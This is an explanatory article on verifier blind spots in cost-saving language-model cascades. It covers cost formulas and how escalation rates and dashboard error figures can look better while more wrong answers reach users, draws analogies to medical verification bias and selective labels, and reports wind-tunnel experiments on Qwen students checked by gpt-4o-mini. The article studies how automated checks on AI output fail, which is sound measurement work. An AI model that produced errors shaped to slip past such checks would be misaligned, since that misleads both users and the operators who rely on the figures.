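# Verifier blind spots in cost-saving model cascades

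## What is a model cascade, and what does its verifier decide?

A model cascade combines two or more language models with different prices. A cheap model answers every query first, and an expensive model takes over only if that answer fails a check. Operators build cascades to save money. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses an illustrative price list for September 2026 in which the most expensive tier costs about 25 times as much as the cheapest, although small models often match large ones on routine classification, extraction and short questions.

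The saving depends on the check, and the wrong answers that pass it are the cascade's blind spot. The user receives these answers without warning, and any quality figure the operator computes from the same check misses the errors too.

In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, a preprint about these errors, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) name the parts of a cascade by their roles. The student is the cheap model. The verifier reads the query and the student's answer, and accepts or rejects that answer without access to the right one. The teacher is the expensive model that writes a replacement for a rejected answer, and it is often the same model as the verifier. Researchers use an oracle, such as an answer key, to determine which answers are correct when they measure a cascade. The cascade itself runs without an oracle, since an operator who had one for live traffic would use it as the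 verifier.

*AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) includes an example. The system receives a passage on the history of tea and is asked when the Chinese emperor Shen Nong drank it. The passage gives about 2737 B.C., but the smaller model, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, answers "He took it in 1990." The verifier compares this answer with the passage, finds no support for it and judges it incorrect, which signals the system to send the question to a larger model. The larger model's answer then goes to the user without a further check. An answer of "1737 B.C." from the smaller model would also have been wrong, but the verifier would probably have been more likely to accept it.

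### Four outcomes

The student's answer is either right or wrong, and the verifier either accepts or rejects it, so each query has one of four outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for a hypothetical batch of 1,000 queries.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student right | 760: right answer delivered | 40: right answer discarded, teacher called | 800 |
| Student wrong | 60: wrong answer delivered | 140: error caught, teacher called | 200 |
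| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Suppose also that the teacher gets 18 of its 180 queries wrong. Every quantity needed to describe the cascade follows from these counts.

| Symbol | Name | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Raw error rate | Share of all queries that the student answers wrongly | 200/1,000 = 0.20 |
| β | Blind-spot rate | Share of the student's wrong answers that the verifier accepts | 60/200 = 0.30 |
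| f | False-reject rate | Share of the student's right answers that the verifier rejects | 40/800 = 0.05 |
| e | Escalation rate | Share of all queries that go to the teacher: q(1−β) + (1−q)f | 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18 |
| qβ | Blind-spot mass | Share of all queries on which the user gets a wrong answer that the verifier accepted | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 |
| ε | Delivered error | Blind-spot mass plus the teacher's errors on escalated queries, as a share of all queries | 0.06 + 0.018 = 0.078 |

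The 60 bad answers in the lower left cell can be expressed as three percentages that are easy to confuse. They are 30% of the student's errors (β), 6% of all traffic (qβ) and 7.3% of the accept stream, the 820 student answers that the verifier passed. A low β does not necessarily mean few hidden errors. If a weaker student fails on 400 queries and the verifier's β is 0.15, 60 bad answers still get through.

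Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, also condition on whether the answer is right, and use the statistical terms type-I error for accepting a wrong answer and type-II error for rejecting a right one. False accepts lower the quality of what the user gets, while false rejects mostly waste money. False rejects can also lower quality, because the teacher may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

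Useful cascades lie between two extremes. If the verifier accepts everything, then β is 1, f and e are 0, and the user gets the student's raw error rate of 20%. If it rejects everything, no student errors reach the user, but the teacher answers all the traffic and the operator pays for a student and a verifier without benefit.

These rates are all averages, so they can hide failures concentrated in one kind of query. Elbakoury and colleagues construct a case in which the cheap model is right on 99% of traffic but wrong on every query in one critical group, such as questions about a particular drug interaction.

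### What a query costs

The average cost of a query is

C = c_S + c_V + e · c_T,

where c_S, c_V and c_T are the costs of one call to the student, the verifier and the teacher. Only the last term carries the factor e. The verifier has to read every answer in order to find the bad ones, so the operator pays for it on all traffic.

Rajput and colleagues are unclear on this point. In their introduction, they describe the frontier model as the verifier and say the cascade pays its price "only on the escalated tail". That is true of calls to the teacher, but the cascade also pays for verifier calls on queries that aren't escalated. Later, when discussing their own experiments, they call verification the dominant expense.

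How much c_V matters depends on which model does the checking and how much it writes. Elbakoury and colleagues use illustrative prices of $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for the small tier, and $5 and $30 for the frontier tier (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a query has 600 tokens and an answer has 400, the student costs $0.60 per thousand queries, and the teacher costs $2.70 at the example's escalation rate of 18%. The verifier reads both the query and the answer, which total 1,000 tokens. The totals below ignore the verifier's instructions and the few tokens of a bare verdict.

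| Arrangement | Verifier, per 1,000 queries | Total, per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Small verifier, bare verdict | $0.20 | $3.50 |
| Frontier verifier, bare verdict | $5.00 | $8.30 |
| Frontier verifier that writes 400 tokens of reasoning first | $17.00 | $20.30 |
| No cascade, teacher answers everything | none | $15.00 |

With a frontier verifier that reasons at length, this cascade costs more than using no cascade. The table simplifies by holding e fixed, since changing the verifier also changes what gets rejected. It still shows why an operator who wants to save money will tend to choose a cheap verifier.

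The cascade costs less than the teacher alone when the acceptance rate, 1 − e, exceeds (c_S + c_V)/c_T. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) derives the same condition for a design without a separate verifier, so c_V drops out. In its example, the large model costs 2.7 times as much as the small one and the cascade accepts 80% of the small model's answers. The average cost is then 1 + 0.2 × 2.7 = 1.54 times that of the small model, which is 43% less than using the large model alone.

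Counting queries also usually overstates the savings, because hard queries tend to be longer and use more tokens. Elbakoury and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example. With a price ratio of 25 and 2% of queries sent to the expensive model, the nominal cost reduction is 16.9-fold. If those queries each use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, the reduction shrinks to 1.46-fold.

### What the check looks at

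Cascades are older than language models. Earlier ones used classifiers that chose from a known list of labels, and free text needed a different kind of check. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the term more broadly, for any probabilistic program that links calls to language models, including one in which a verifier filters another model's solutions. This definition doesn't require a cheap model to run before an expensive one, so today's cost-saving cascades share the paper's term more than its purpose.

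*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) introduced the cost-saving version for language models. Its verifier is a separate, small DistilBERT model trained on labelled examples to score how reliable an answer is for a given query. In one task, the cascade reads the direction of the gold price from news headlines. It asks GPT-J first and keeps the answer if the score exceeds 0.96. Otherwise it asks J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and then GPT-4 if that answer also scores too low. Compared with GPT-4 alone, the cascade cut the cost by 80% and raised accuracy by 1.5%. Accuracy can improve because cheaper models are sometimes right where GPT-4 is wrong, which happens on about 6% of the headlines for some of them.

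AutoMix, by Aggarwal and colleagues, has no separate scorer. The small model checks its own answer against the source passage several times, with some randomness, and the share of "correct" verdicts becomes the confidence score. In the simpler version, a threshold on that score determines whether the answer is accepted. The other version treats the score as a noisy measure of how hard the query is, and can also keep an answer that is probably wrong if no larger model seems likely to do better. The system may therefore accept an error deliberately to save computation, though the user still gets a wrong answer. Aggarwal and colleagues reported a saving of over 50% at comparable performance.

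A student's confidence can also be estimated from its token probabilities, from a probe trained on its internal activations, or by prompting it for a confidence score. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey, reports a benchmark of eight such methods in which prompted scores matched correctness poorly, while probes and a measure based on token probabilities did better. Self-checks avoid the cost of a second model, but they rely on the model that made a mistake to detect it.

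The symbols β and f apply to both kinds of check, because each ends in a decision to accept or reject. When that decision depends on whether a score passes a threshold, raising the threshold never increases β or decreases f. Lowering both at once requires a score that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

The design of Dou and colleagues shows the state of self-checking as of July 2026. The student answers a multiple-choice question 16 times, and the system scores each option by the share of samples that did not choose it. If the student picks A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each, A scores 0.375 and B scores 0.75. The system then keeps the options that score at or below a cut-off, which it has set using questions with known answers. With a cut-off of 0.50, only A remains and the cascade accepts it. With a cut-off of 0.80, both A and B remain, so the query goes to the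 larger model.

### Routers decide earlier

A router also divides traffic between cheap and expensive models, but it chooses a model before any answer exists. In *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) distinguish the two methods by what each must estimate. A router must predict from the query how well a model will do, while a cascade must judge an answer that a model has already generated. They find that the accuracy of these estimates is the critical factor for both methods.

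Routing avoids the cost of a discarded first attempt, but a router has less information than a cascade because it chooses a model before seeing any answer. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine traffic in which nothing about a query predicts whether the cheap model, which is right 90% of the time, will answer it correctly. To reach 98% accuracy with an expensive model that is right 99% of the time, the router must send that model almost 89% of queries, which leaves almost no saving. A cascade could still find clues in the cheap model's answers. A router can also deliver a wrong cheap answer unflagged, but this doesn't count as a false accept because the router never judged the answer.

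Current systems combine routing with cascading. Moslem and Kelleher describe CRE-Router, a 2026 design that first sorts queries into clusters and assigns each cluster a model. A small classifier then checks the answers from the efficient models and escalates those it labels poor. It does not check answers that came directly from a strong model.

### Speculative decoding and the missing guarantee

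A cascade closely resembles speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up a large model. In both, a small model drafts and a large one checks, and with speculative decoding the result is provably as good as the large model's own output. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) reported a two- to threefold speed-up on the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL with no change to the outputs.

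The check works on single tokens. Let D(x) be the probability that the draft model gives to token x at some position, and P(x) the probability that the large model gives it. The draft model samples a token. If D(x) is no larger than P(x), the token stays. If D(x) is larger, the token stays with probability P(x)/D(x); otherwise the algorithm discards it, along with the draft tokens after it, and samples a replacement in proportion to max(0, P − D), the amounts by which the draft model had underrated each token. So a token that the draft model proposes with probability 0.8, and that the large model would produce with probability 0.6, survives three times in four, and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. In general, accepted drafts contribute min(P, D) to a token's probability and replacements contribute max(0, P − D). The two add up to P exactly, whatever the draft model does. A poor draft model costs time and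 leaves the distribution of outputs untouched. (In the original paper q and β stand for the draft model's distribution and the rate at which its tokens survive, which have nothing to do with the q and β above.)

The proof for speculative decoding needs P(x), which the large model computes whenever it runs. A cascade's verifier has no comparable number for whether a claim is true. As Rajput and colleagues note, it must check the claim against a judgment it infers itself, and that judgment can be wrong in either direction. The system doesn't detect false accepts, so no resampling step corrects them. The student's quality therefore affects what users receive as well as what the operator pays, and the problem gets worse if the operator retrains the student on the verifier's decisions. Speculative decoding guarantees only fidelity to the large model, so its output is wrong as often as that model's.

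A cascade that has answer keys can have a weaker, statistical guarantee. Dou and colleagues set their cut-off so that the right answer falls outside the surviving options on at most a chosen share α of queries. Whenever the cascade accepts a wrong answer from the first model, the right answer has fallen outside those options, so the blind-spot mass qβ is at most α on average. The bound requires new queries to resemble the labelled ones statistically and answers to come from a finite list. Dou and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work.

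## Why can the monitoring figures improve while more wrong answers are delivered?

An operator without an answer key usually watches the escalation rate, which drives costs, and the verifier's ratings of the delivered answers. Both figures come from the verifier's decisions, so both can improve while users receive more wrong answers.

### A better student that hides more errors

Suppose an operator replaces the student with a better one and keeps the same verifier and teacher. The old student is wrong on 20% of queries, and the verifier accepts 10% of those errors. The new student is wrong on only 15%, but its mistakes look more plausible and the verifier accepts half of them. The verifier rejects 5% of right answers from either student. The escalation rates are then

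old student: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22

new student: 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.1175

We assume for the rest of the table that the teacher gets 10% of escalated queries wrong, whichever student is in place, and that the verifier would reject half of the teacher's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones if it read them. Dashboard error is the verifier's estimate of the error rate across all the answers the cascade delivers.

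| | Old student | New student |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error rate (q) | 20% | 15% |
| Blind-spot rate (β) | 10% | 50% |
| Escalation rate (e) | 22% | 11.75% |
| Dashboard error | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Blind-spot mass (qβ) | 2% | 7.5% |
| Teacher's errors, share of all queries | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Delivered error (ε) | 4.2% | 8.7% |

The student has improved, and both spending on the teacher and the error shown on the dashboard fall by almost half. But the hidden errors nearly quadruple, and a user is twice as likely to get a wrong answer.

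Rearranging the formula for the escalation rate shows where the saving comes from:

qβ = f + (1 − f)q − e

If q and f stay the same, each one-point drop in the escalation rate means a one-point rise in hidden errors. In the example, escalation falls by 10.25 points. The student's lower error rate accounts for 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 of them. The other 5.5 come from the rise in blind-spot mass, from 2% to 7.5%, and the bill doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

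### What the escalation rate leaves open

The operator sees e but doesn't know q, β or f, which leaves one equation with three unknowns. Consider two cascades that both escalate 13.5% of their queries:

| | q | β | f | Caught errors + false rejects | Hidden errors (qβ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.090 + 0.045 | 1% |
| Cascade B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.064 | 0.090 + 0.045 | 21% |

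In statistical terms, e does not identify the hidden error. More traffic would only make the 13.5% more precise. Without further information, the hidden errors could be anything from 0% of queries, if every accepted answer is right, to 86.5%, if every accepted answer is wrong. Knowing f alone doesn't narrow this range. With f at 5%, the escalation rate would also be 13.5% if the student were always wrong and the verifier accepted 86.5% of its answers.

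An operator who knows both β and f can solve for the raw error rate:

q = (e − f) / (1 − β − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that rate other models' output. The formula has no solution when the denominator is zero, which happens when a test is positive equally often for the sick and the healthy. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that such a test carries no information about how many people are sick.

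To use the formula, the operator must measure β and f on answers whose correctness is known, and those measurements can go out of date. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's calibration for another model requires "judge-invariance", meaning that the judge's error rates stay the same when the model changes. That condition fails in the example above. If the operator measured β at 10% with the old student and applies it to the new one, the formula gives q = 0.0675/0.85, or 7.9%, and hidden errors of 0.8%. The true values are 15% and 7.5%. Hidden errors would therefore appear to have fallen by more than half.

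### How the verifier rates answers it has already accepted

The operator computes the dashboard error by running the verifier again on the delivered answers and counting the rejections. Rajput and colleagues keep the verifier fixed, with the same model, prompt, temperature and random seed, and they store its verdicts. It therefore always gives the same verdict on the same query and answer, and cannot reject an answer it has already accepted. The accept stream gets a score of 100% however many errors it contains, so the dashboard error provides no separate evidence about the quality of those answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same problem with a judge that marks every response correct, which produces a perfect score whatever the true accuracy.

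That leaves only the teacher's answers, which make up a share e of what the cascade delivers. If the verifier rejects a share r of them, then

dashboard error = (1 − e) × 0 + e × r = e × r

In the example, r is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.095. Multiplying r by the two escalation rates gives the 2.1% and 1.1% in the table. The dashboard error fell only because the cascade called the teacher less often, so it adds no information beyond the escalation rate. Nearly half of the answers the dashboard counts as errors are right answers from the teacher.

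A simulation by Rajput and colleagues shows that the dashboard error can have little to do with real errors. It uses simple classifiers in place of language models, and its verifier accepts every answer in one region of the inputs. The dashboard error was 4.6%, while the true delivered error was 24.9%. Because the simulated teacher always gives the right label, every answer the dashboard counted as an error must have been right, and every real error must have been a student answer that the verifier had accepted. With real language models, Rajput and colleagues measured a dashboard error near 3% while the true error reached 32%.

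A reading of zero can't be corrected afterwards either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model judge that monitored transaction agents in production. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. When the reported rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen correction formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the judge's specificity. The paper concludes that a 0% reading puts no limit on the true defect rate without independent human data. That judge could have flagged some defects, but a fixed verifier that rereads answers it has already accepted is certain to report zero.

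Sampling the verifier afresh removes this certainty, because a language model that generates its verdict with some randomness may reject an answer that it accepted the first time. Suppose the new student makes 1,500 errors on 10,000 queries, and the verifier always accepts 600 of them, always rejects another 600, and accepts each of the remaining 300 borderline errors half of the time. On the first pass it accepts 750 errors, 150 of them borderline. On a second pass it rejects about 75 of those borderline errors and accepts the other 675 errors again. It will also reject some right answers. If it rejects 2% of the 8,075 right answers in the accept stream, or about 160, the reported error of the accept stream is 2.7%, while the true error is 8.5%. A second pass of this kind measures how often the verifier's verdict changes, so it misses errors that the verifier always accepts.

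A different model can do better if it catches errors the verifier missed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses an example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With such a judge, the measured error in the accept stream would be 11.5% for the old student and 15.1% for the new one. Both figures are much higher than the true rates of 2.6% and 8.5%, but the operator would see the increase. However, the errors in the accept stream have already passed one verifier, so they may be unusually hard to spot. If the new judge accepts 90% of them, it rejects right and wrong answers equally often, and the measured error is 10% for both students.

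### Missing labels in medicine

Medical researchers faced a similar problem long before language models. They measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard such as a biopsy. Biopsies are invasive, so patients who test negative often don't have one, which can bias the accuracy estimate. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, credits the term "work-up bias" to Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) and "verification bias" to Begg and Greenes (1983). It is also called partial verification bias.

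Alonzo gives an example with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are sick. The test is positive for 80 of the sick patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors verify all 170 positives but only 10% of the 830 negatives. The verified group contains 80 sick patients who tested positive and 2 who tested negative, so the test seems to catch 98% of cases when it catches 80%. In a cascade, a wrong answer corresponds to a sick patient and a rejection to a positive test. The verifier's β would be 20% but would appear to be about 2%.

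Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that extrapolates from the verified patients. Two of the 83 verified negatives were sick, which suggests 20 among all 830, and 80/(80 + 20) gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. The method assumes that doctors choose whom to verify at random among patients with the same test result. The estimate also depends on small numbers, and would have been 67% if four of the 83 verified negatives had been sick. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, warns about this situation, in which there are few false negatives.

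This bias can be large. Alonzo reports on 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound test of the heart. Doctors checked 62.5% of the positives with angiography but only 6.9% of the negatives. Among the patients they checked, the ultrasound test caught 74.1% of coronary artery disease cases. The Begg–Greenes correction lowers that estimate to 24.0%. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 in which 26% had unrecognised verification bias.

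A cascade is in a worse position than these studies because none of its "negatives" are checked again. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, calls this extreme verification bias. In his hypothetical example, 82 patients have both a CT and an MRI scan for lung cancer, and the 21 who are negative on both never have a biopsy, so nobody can calculate what share of the cancers either scan catches. We can still tell that CT found cancer in 26 of the 82 patients and gave false positives for 13. In a cascade, the equivalent figures are q(1 − β) and (1 − q)f, the two parts of the escalation rate.

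Broemeling also shows that the two scans can be compared, because the unknown number of cancers cancels out of the ratio between them. CT found 26 cancers and MRI found 23, so CT catches 1.13 times as many. An operator could compare two verifiers this way by running both on the same student answers and checking every answer that either one rejects. This would show which verifier catches more errors, though both might still miss most of them.

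Even the rejected answers in a cascade are checked only against the teacher's answer, which can be wrong. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) discusses what happens when different patients get different reference standards. In a study of a physical test for elbow fractures, patients with a positive result were due for an X-ray, while those with a negative result got a follow-up phone call. Some patients with negative results had X-rays anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these to correct the figures, the probability that a negative result meant no fracture fell below the desired 97%. An operator makes a similar mistake by judging rejected answers against the teacher's and treating accepted ones as right unless a user complains. Users who didn't already know the answer may have no reason to complain.

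### Selective labels

Machine learning researchers call the broader issue the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant. The paper's method for comparing algorithms with judges, called contraction, relies on differences between decision-makers, which a cascade with one fixed verifier doesn't have.

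Other corrections assume positivity, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that a model's average loss isn't identified under selective labels without further assumptions, and it adopts positivity as one of them. If doctors verify one in ten patients of some kind, weighting can count each verified patient as ten. An accepted answer in a cascade has no chance of getting a second answer, so weighting can't correct for the missing labels.

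The problem can remain even when the operator's logs contain everything the verifier read. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard adjustments often fail even when the decision-maker used no hidden information. Rejected answers may also be a poor guide to accepted ones. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained models to predict from electrocardiograms which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, using only patients whom doctors had sent for invasive testing. Among such patients, the models had an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting major cardiac events within 30 days, which is worse than chance.

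The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the outcomes differ, but Schubert and colleagues give a plausible mechanism. Doctors tend to test patients who have a normal electrocardiogram only when something else, such as their symptoms, is worrying. Among tested patients, a normal reading can therefore become a sign of disease. An error detector trained only on a verifier's rejections could pick up similarly misleading patterns.

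### What the figures can still show

The escalation rate still shows exactly how often the teacher is called, and a sudden change in it is informative. With 10,000 queries a day and an escalation rate of 22%, chance alone will usually move the daily figure by less than a percentage point. If harder queries arrive and the old student's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, while the verifier still catches 90% of errors, escalation rises to 30.5%. The operator would notice this within a day. A stricter verifier could cause a similar jump by rejecting more right answers, so someone has to check a sample of the rejected answers to find the cause.

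Checking rejections also puts a lower limit on the raw error rate, q. With the old student, the verifier catches errors on 18% of all queries, so q must be at least 18%. With the new student, the limit is 7.5%, half of the true 15%. Checking rejections sets no useful upper limit, because rejected answers can't be used to estimate how many accepted ones are wrong.

Dividing the dashboard error by the escalation rate gives a more useful figure, r, the share of the teacher's answers that the verifier rejects. In the example, r is 9.5% with both students. If r rose to 20% after a provider updated the teacher, the operator would have good reason to investigate, because either the teacher's answers had got worse or the verifier had started to reject more good ones.

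Steady monitoring figures are much weaker evidence than sudden changes. If a cascade drifted from cascade A's rates to cascade B's, its hidden errors would rise from 1% to 21% of queries while escalation stayed at 13.5%. To detect that drift, an operator needs an audit, which checks some accepted answers against ground truth obtained independently of the verifier.

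## How is a verifier's blind spot measured, and what has been found on real models?

Researchers can measure the blind-spot rate β directly on a task that has an answer key, as long as the verifier never sees the key. Rajput and colleagues call this setup a wind tunnel, and their experiments with it are the main direct evidence on hidden errors in cascades of real language models.

### Hiding the answer key

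The student writes its reasoning and a final answer to a mathematics problem, and the verifier judges the whole solution. A program separately compares the final answer with the answer key, but the result does not affect which answers go to the teacher or what the student learns from.

Rajput and colleagues took problems from two standard benchmarks, GSM8K and the hard end of MATH. For GSM8K's grade-school word problems, the student's final answer has to match the key exactly. For the competition problems from MATH, the program accepts any expression that is mathematically equivalent to the key. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same basic design, in which verifiers judge solutions without reference answers.

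The fixed verifier, with its stored verdicts, is a drawback for monitoring a cascade but helps in an experiment. Because the verifier can't change, any change in the results from one round to the next must come from the student's answers.

Only wrong answers count towards β, so the estimate is much less precise than one based on all the problems would be. Suppose a student gets 40 of 300 problems wrong and the verifier accepts 16 of those 40 answers. The estimate of β is 40%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 55%. With 400 wrong answers, the interval would narrow to between 35% and 45%, but a student that gets 4% of problems wrong would need to attempt 10,000 problems to make that many mistakes.

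These are Wilson intervals, which Rajput and colleagues use throughout. They suit small samples and rates close to 0 or 1. If the verifier accepted none of the 40 wrong answers, the usual textbook interval would shrink to zero, as if the verifier could never fail, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 9%. The Wilson interval accounts only for chance in which problems were sampled and does not account for mistakes in the answer key.

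### Why planted errors won't do

A simpler test is to insert mistakes into correct solutions and count how many the verifier catches, but planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones the student makes.

Suppose a shop sells 40 loaves in the morning and 20% more than that in the afternoon, and the question asks for the day's total. The right answer is 40 + 48 = 88. A researcher might plant an error by changing the 48 to 58, which anyone who redoes the multiplication will notice. A student might instead misread "20% more" as "20% of" and answer 40 + 8 = 48. The arithmetic is correct, so a verifier that checks the calculation line by line could easily accept it.

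If 80% of a student's errors are misreadings and the rest are arithmetic slips, and the verifier accepts half of the misreadings and 5% of the slips, then β, the share of all errors it accepts, is 41%. A test that used only planted arithmetic slips would estimate β at 5%.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, makes the same point more formally. Each wrong answer has its own probability of getting past the verifier, and β is the average of these probabilities over one particular student's errors. A verifier can therefore be excellent at catching random errors but poor at catching its student's errors. Han concludes that measurements must use the student's own mistakes, and cites a 2025 study by Tsui of 14 open models. When checking their own work, the models missed an average of 64.5% of their errors, although they caught the same errors when these came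 from an outside source. Tsui tested models checking their own work, and Han's own experiments are simulations, so neither measures how large the difference is when a separate model does the checking.

The wind tunnel meets this requirement because every error in it comes from the student under test.

### The dashboard experiment

The student in this experiment was Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. In each round, Rajput and colleagues fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers to problems that the verifier had rejected. They then tested the cascade on 300 GSM8K problems kept out of the training data. They also ran a control with a student they never retrained.

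| Cascade | Dashboard error | True delivered error | 95% interval for the true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student (control) | about 3% | about 13% | 10–17% |
| Retrained student, lowest | about 3% | 14% | 11–18% |
| Retrained student, highest | about 3% | 32% | 27–37% |

The intervals treat each true error as a share of 300 problems. Rajput and colleagues report the dashboard figure for the retrained cascade, but that cascade is the same as the control until it is first retrained.

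The gap between 3% and 32% combines two effects. In an ordinary cascade, with no retraining, about 13% of answers were wrong while the dashboard showed about 3%, which is already a gap of about 10 percentage points. The rest of the gap appeared only when the researchers retrained the student and its answers got worse, so the 13% figure is the relevant one for an operator who never retrains.

The verifier in this experiment was also hardly better at the task than the student. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), gpt-4o-mini solves 93.2% of GSM8K and Qwen2.5-7B solves 91.6%. A stronger verifier might catch many more errors.

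Rajput and colleagues intended to report the blind-spot mass and the teacher's errors separately, but for this experiment they discuss only the total. The 13% is therefore an upper limit on the blind-spot mass.

### When the key is wrong

The measurement depends on the answer key being right. If the student solves a problem correctly but the key contains a mistake, the program marks the student's answer wrong and the verifier will probably accept it. The experiment then records a hidden error that doesn't exist. The same thing happens if the key is correct but the program fails to recognise the student's answer, perhaps because the student wrote "eighteen" instead of "18".

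Let λ be the share of answers marked wrong that are in fact right. The verifier accepts the real errors at the rate β and the right answers at the rate 1 − f, so the experiment will show

observed β = (1 − λ)β + λ(1 − f)

With f at 5%, the effect is large:

| Share of "wrong" answers that are right (λ) | Observed β if the true β is 5% | Observed β if the true β is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 30% |
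| 10% | 14% | 37% |
| 30% | 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% |

When λ is 30%, a verifier that misses one error in 20 appears to miss almost a third. The bias is greatest for good verifiers, because they treat right and wrong answers most differently. A researcher who knew λ and f could solve the formula for the true β, but finding λ requires reading the answers that the program marked wrong.

A few mistakes in the answer key can produce a large λ, because λ is a share of the student's apparent errors, not of all problems. *KisMATH* (2025) checked 1,000 GSM8K test problems for cases where the answer from OpenAI's o3 model differed from the key, and found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions. If a student correctly solves the 1.1% of problems with wrong keys, and appears to fail on 4.1% of all problems, λ is 27%.

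Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found more faults by giving problems to several leading models and reading every problem on which at least one model disagreed with the key. Of 300 GSM8K problems, 26 were badly posed and one had the wrong answer, so 9% were faulty, although the paper's introduction gives the rate as 5%. One faulty problem begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls". A student could reasonably use either number, so a verifier could reasonably accept both answers, but the key allows only one.

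Both searches could miss faulty problems on which the models happened to agree with the key, and Vendrow and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found invalid questions in GSM8K that these searches had missed. It used statistical patterns in models' answers to pick out suspicious questions for an expert to review.

The effect on the dashboard experiment depends on how often models disagree with the key on faulty problems. Vendrow and colleagues note that leading models score about 95% on GSM8K with the faulty problems included, so those problems account for at most about 5 points of such models' error. If they add a similar amount to the cascade's error, they explain less than half of its 13%. They also explain little of the rise to 32%, because the test problems were the same throughout.

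### More wrong answers than expected

There is a larger discrepancy in the raw error rates. Rajput and colleagues also tested students of other sizes on GSM8K, and counted 67 wrong answers in 300 (22%) from the largest, Qwen2.5-32B. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives the same model an accuracy of 95.9%, which would mean about 12 wrong answers. The other students that can be compared also made, or may have made, more errors than expected.

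| Student | Accuracy in Qwen's report | Expected wrong answers in 300 | Wrong answers in the cascade study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.6% | 151 | about 170 at most |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 25 | about 70 at least |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.8% | 16 | about 75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.9% | 12 | 67 |

Only 67 is an exact published count. The limits for the two smaller students come from the range of about 70 to 170 that Rajput and colleagues give for all their samples of wrong answers. The figure for the 14B student is inferred from the width of its published confidence interval.

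Sixty-seven errors where 12 were expected is too many to be chance. Faulty problems don't explain the gap either, since they should have lowered Qwen's own score too. The remaining explanation is differences in how the two teams ran or scored the models, but neither paper shows which difference was responsible.

The students may really have performed worse, for example because of a different prompt. The 67 answers would then be real errors and the measured β would be correct for this setup, though the students would be unusually error-prone for these models. Or the scoring program may have failed to recognise right answers, which would raise the observed β as the formula describes. A third possibility is that a length limit cut off some solutions before the final answer. A verifier would presumably reject most of these, which would lower the observed β.

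The β measured for the 32B student has an interval of roughly 35% to 65%. Suppose 12 of the 67 answers were real errors and the other 55 were right answers that the program failed to recognise. A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers would accept about 52 of those 55, so the observed β would be at least 78%. If the 55 were instead all cut-off solutions that the verifier rejected, the observed β could not exceed 12/67, or 18%. Both figures fall outside the interval, so under these assumptions neither fault alone can explain all of the extra errors.

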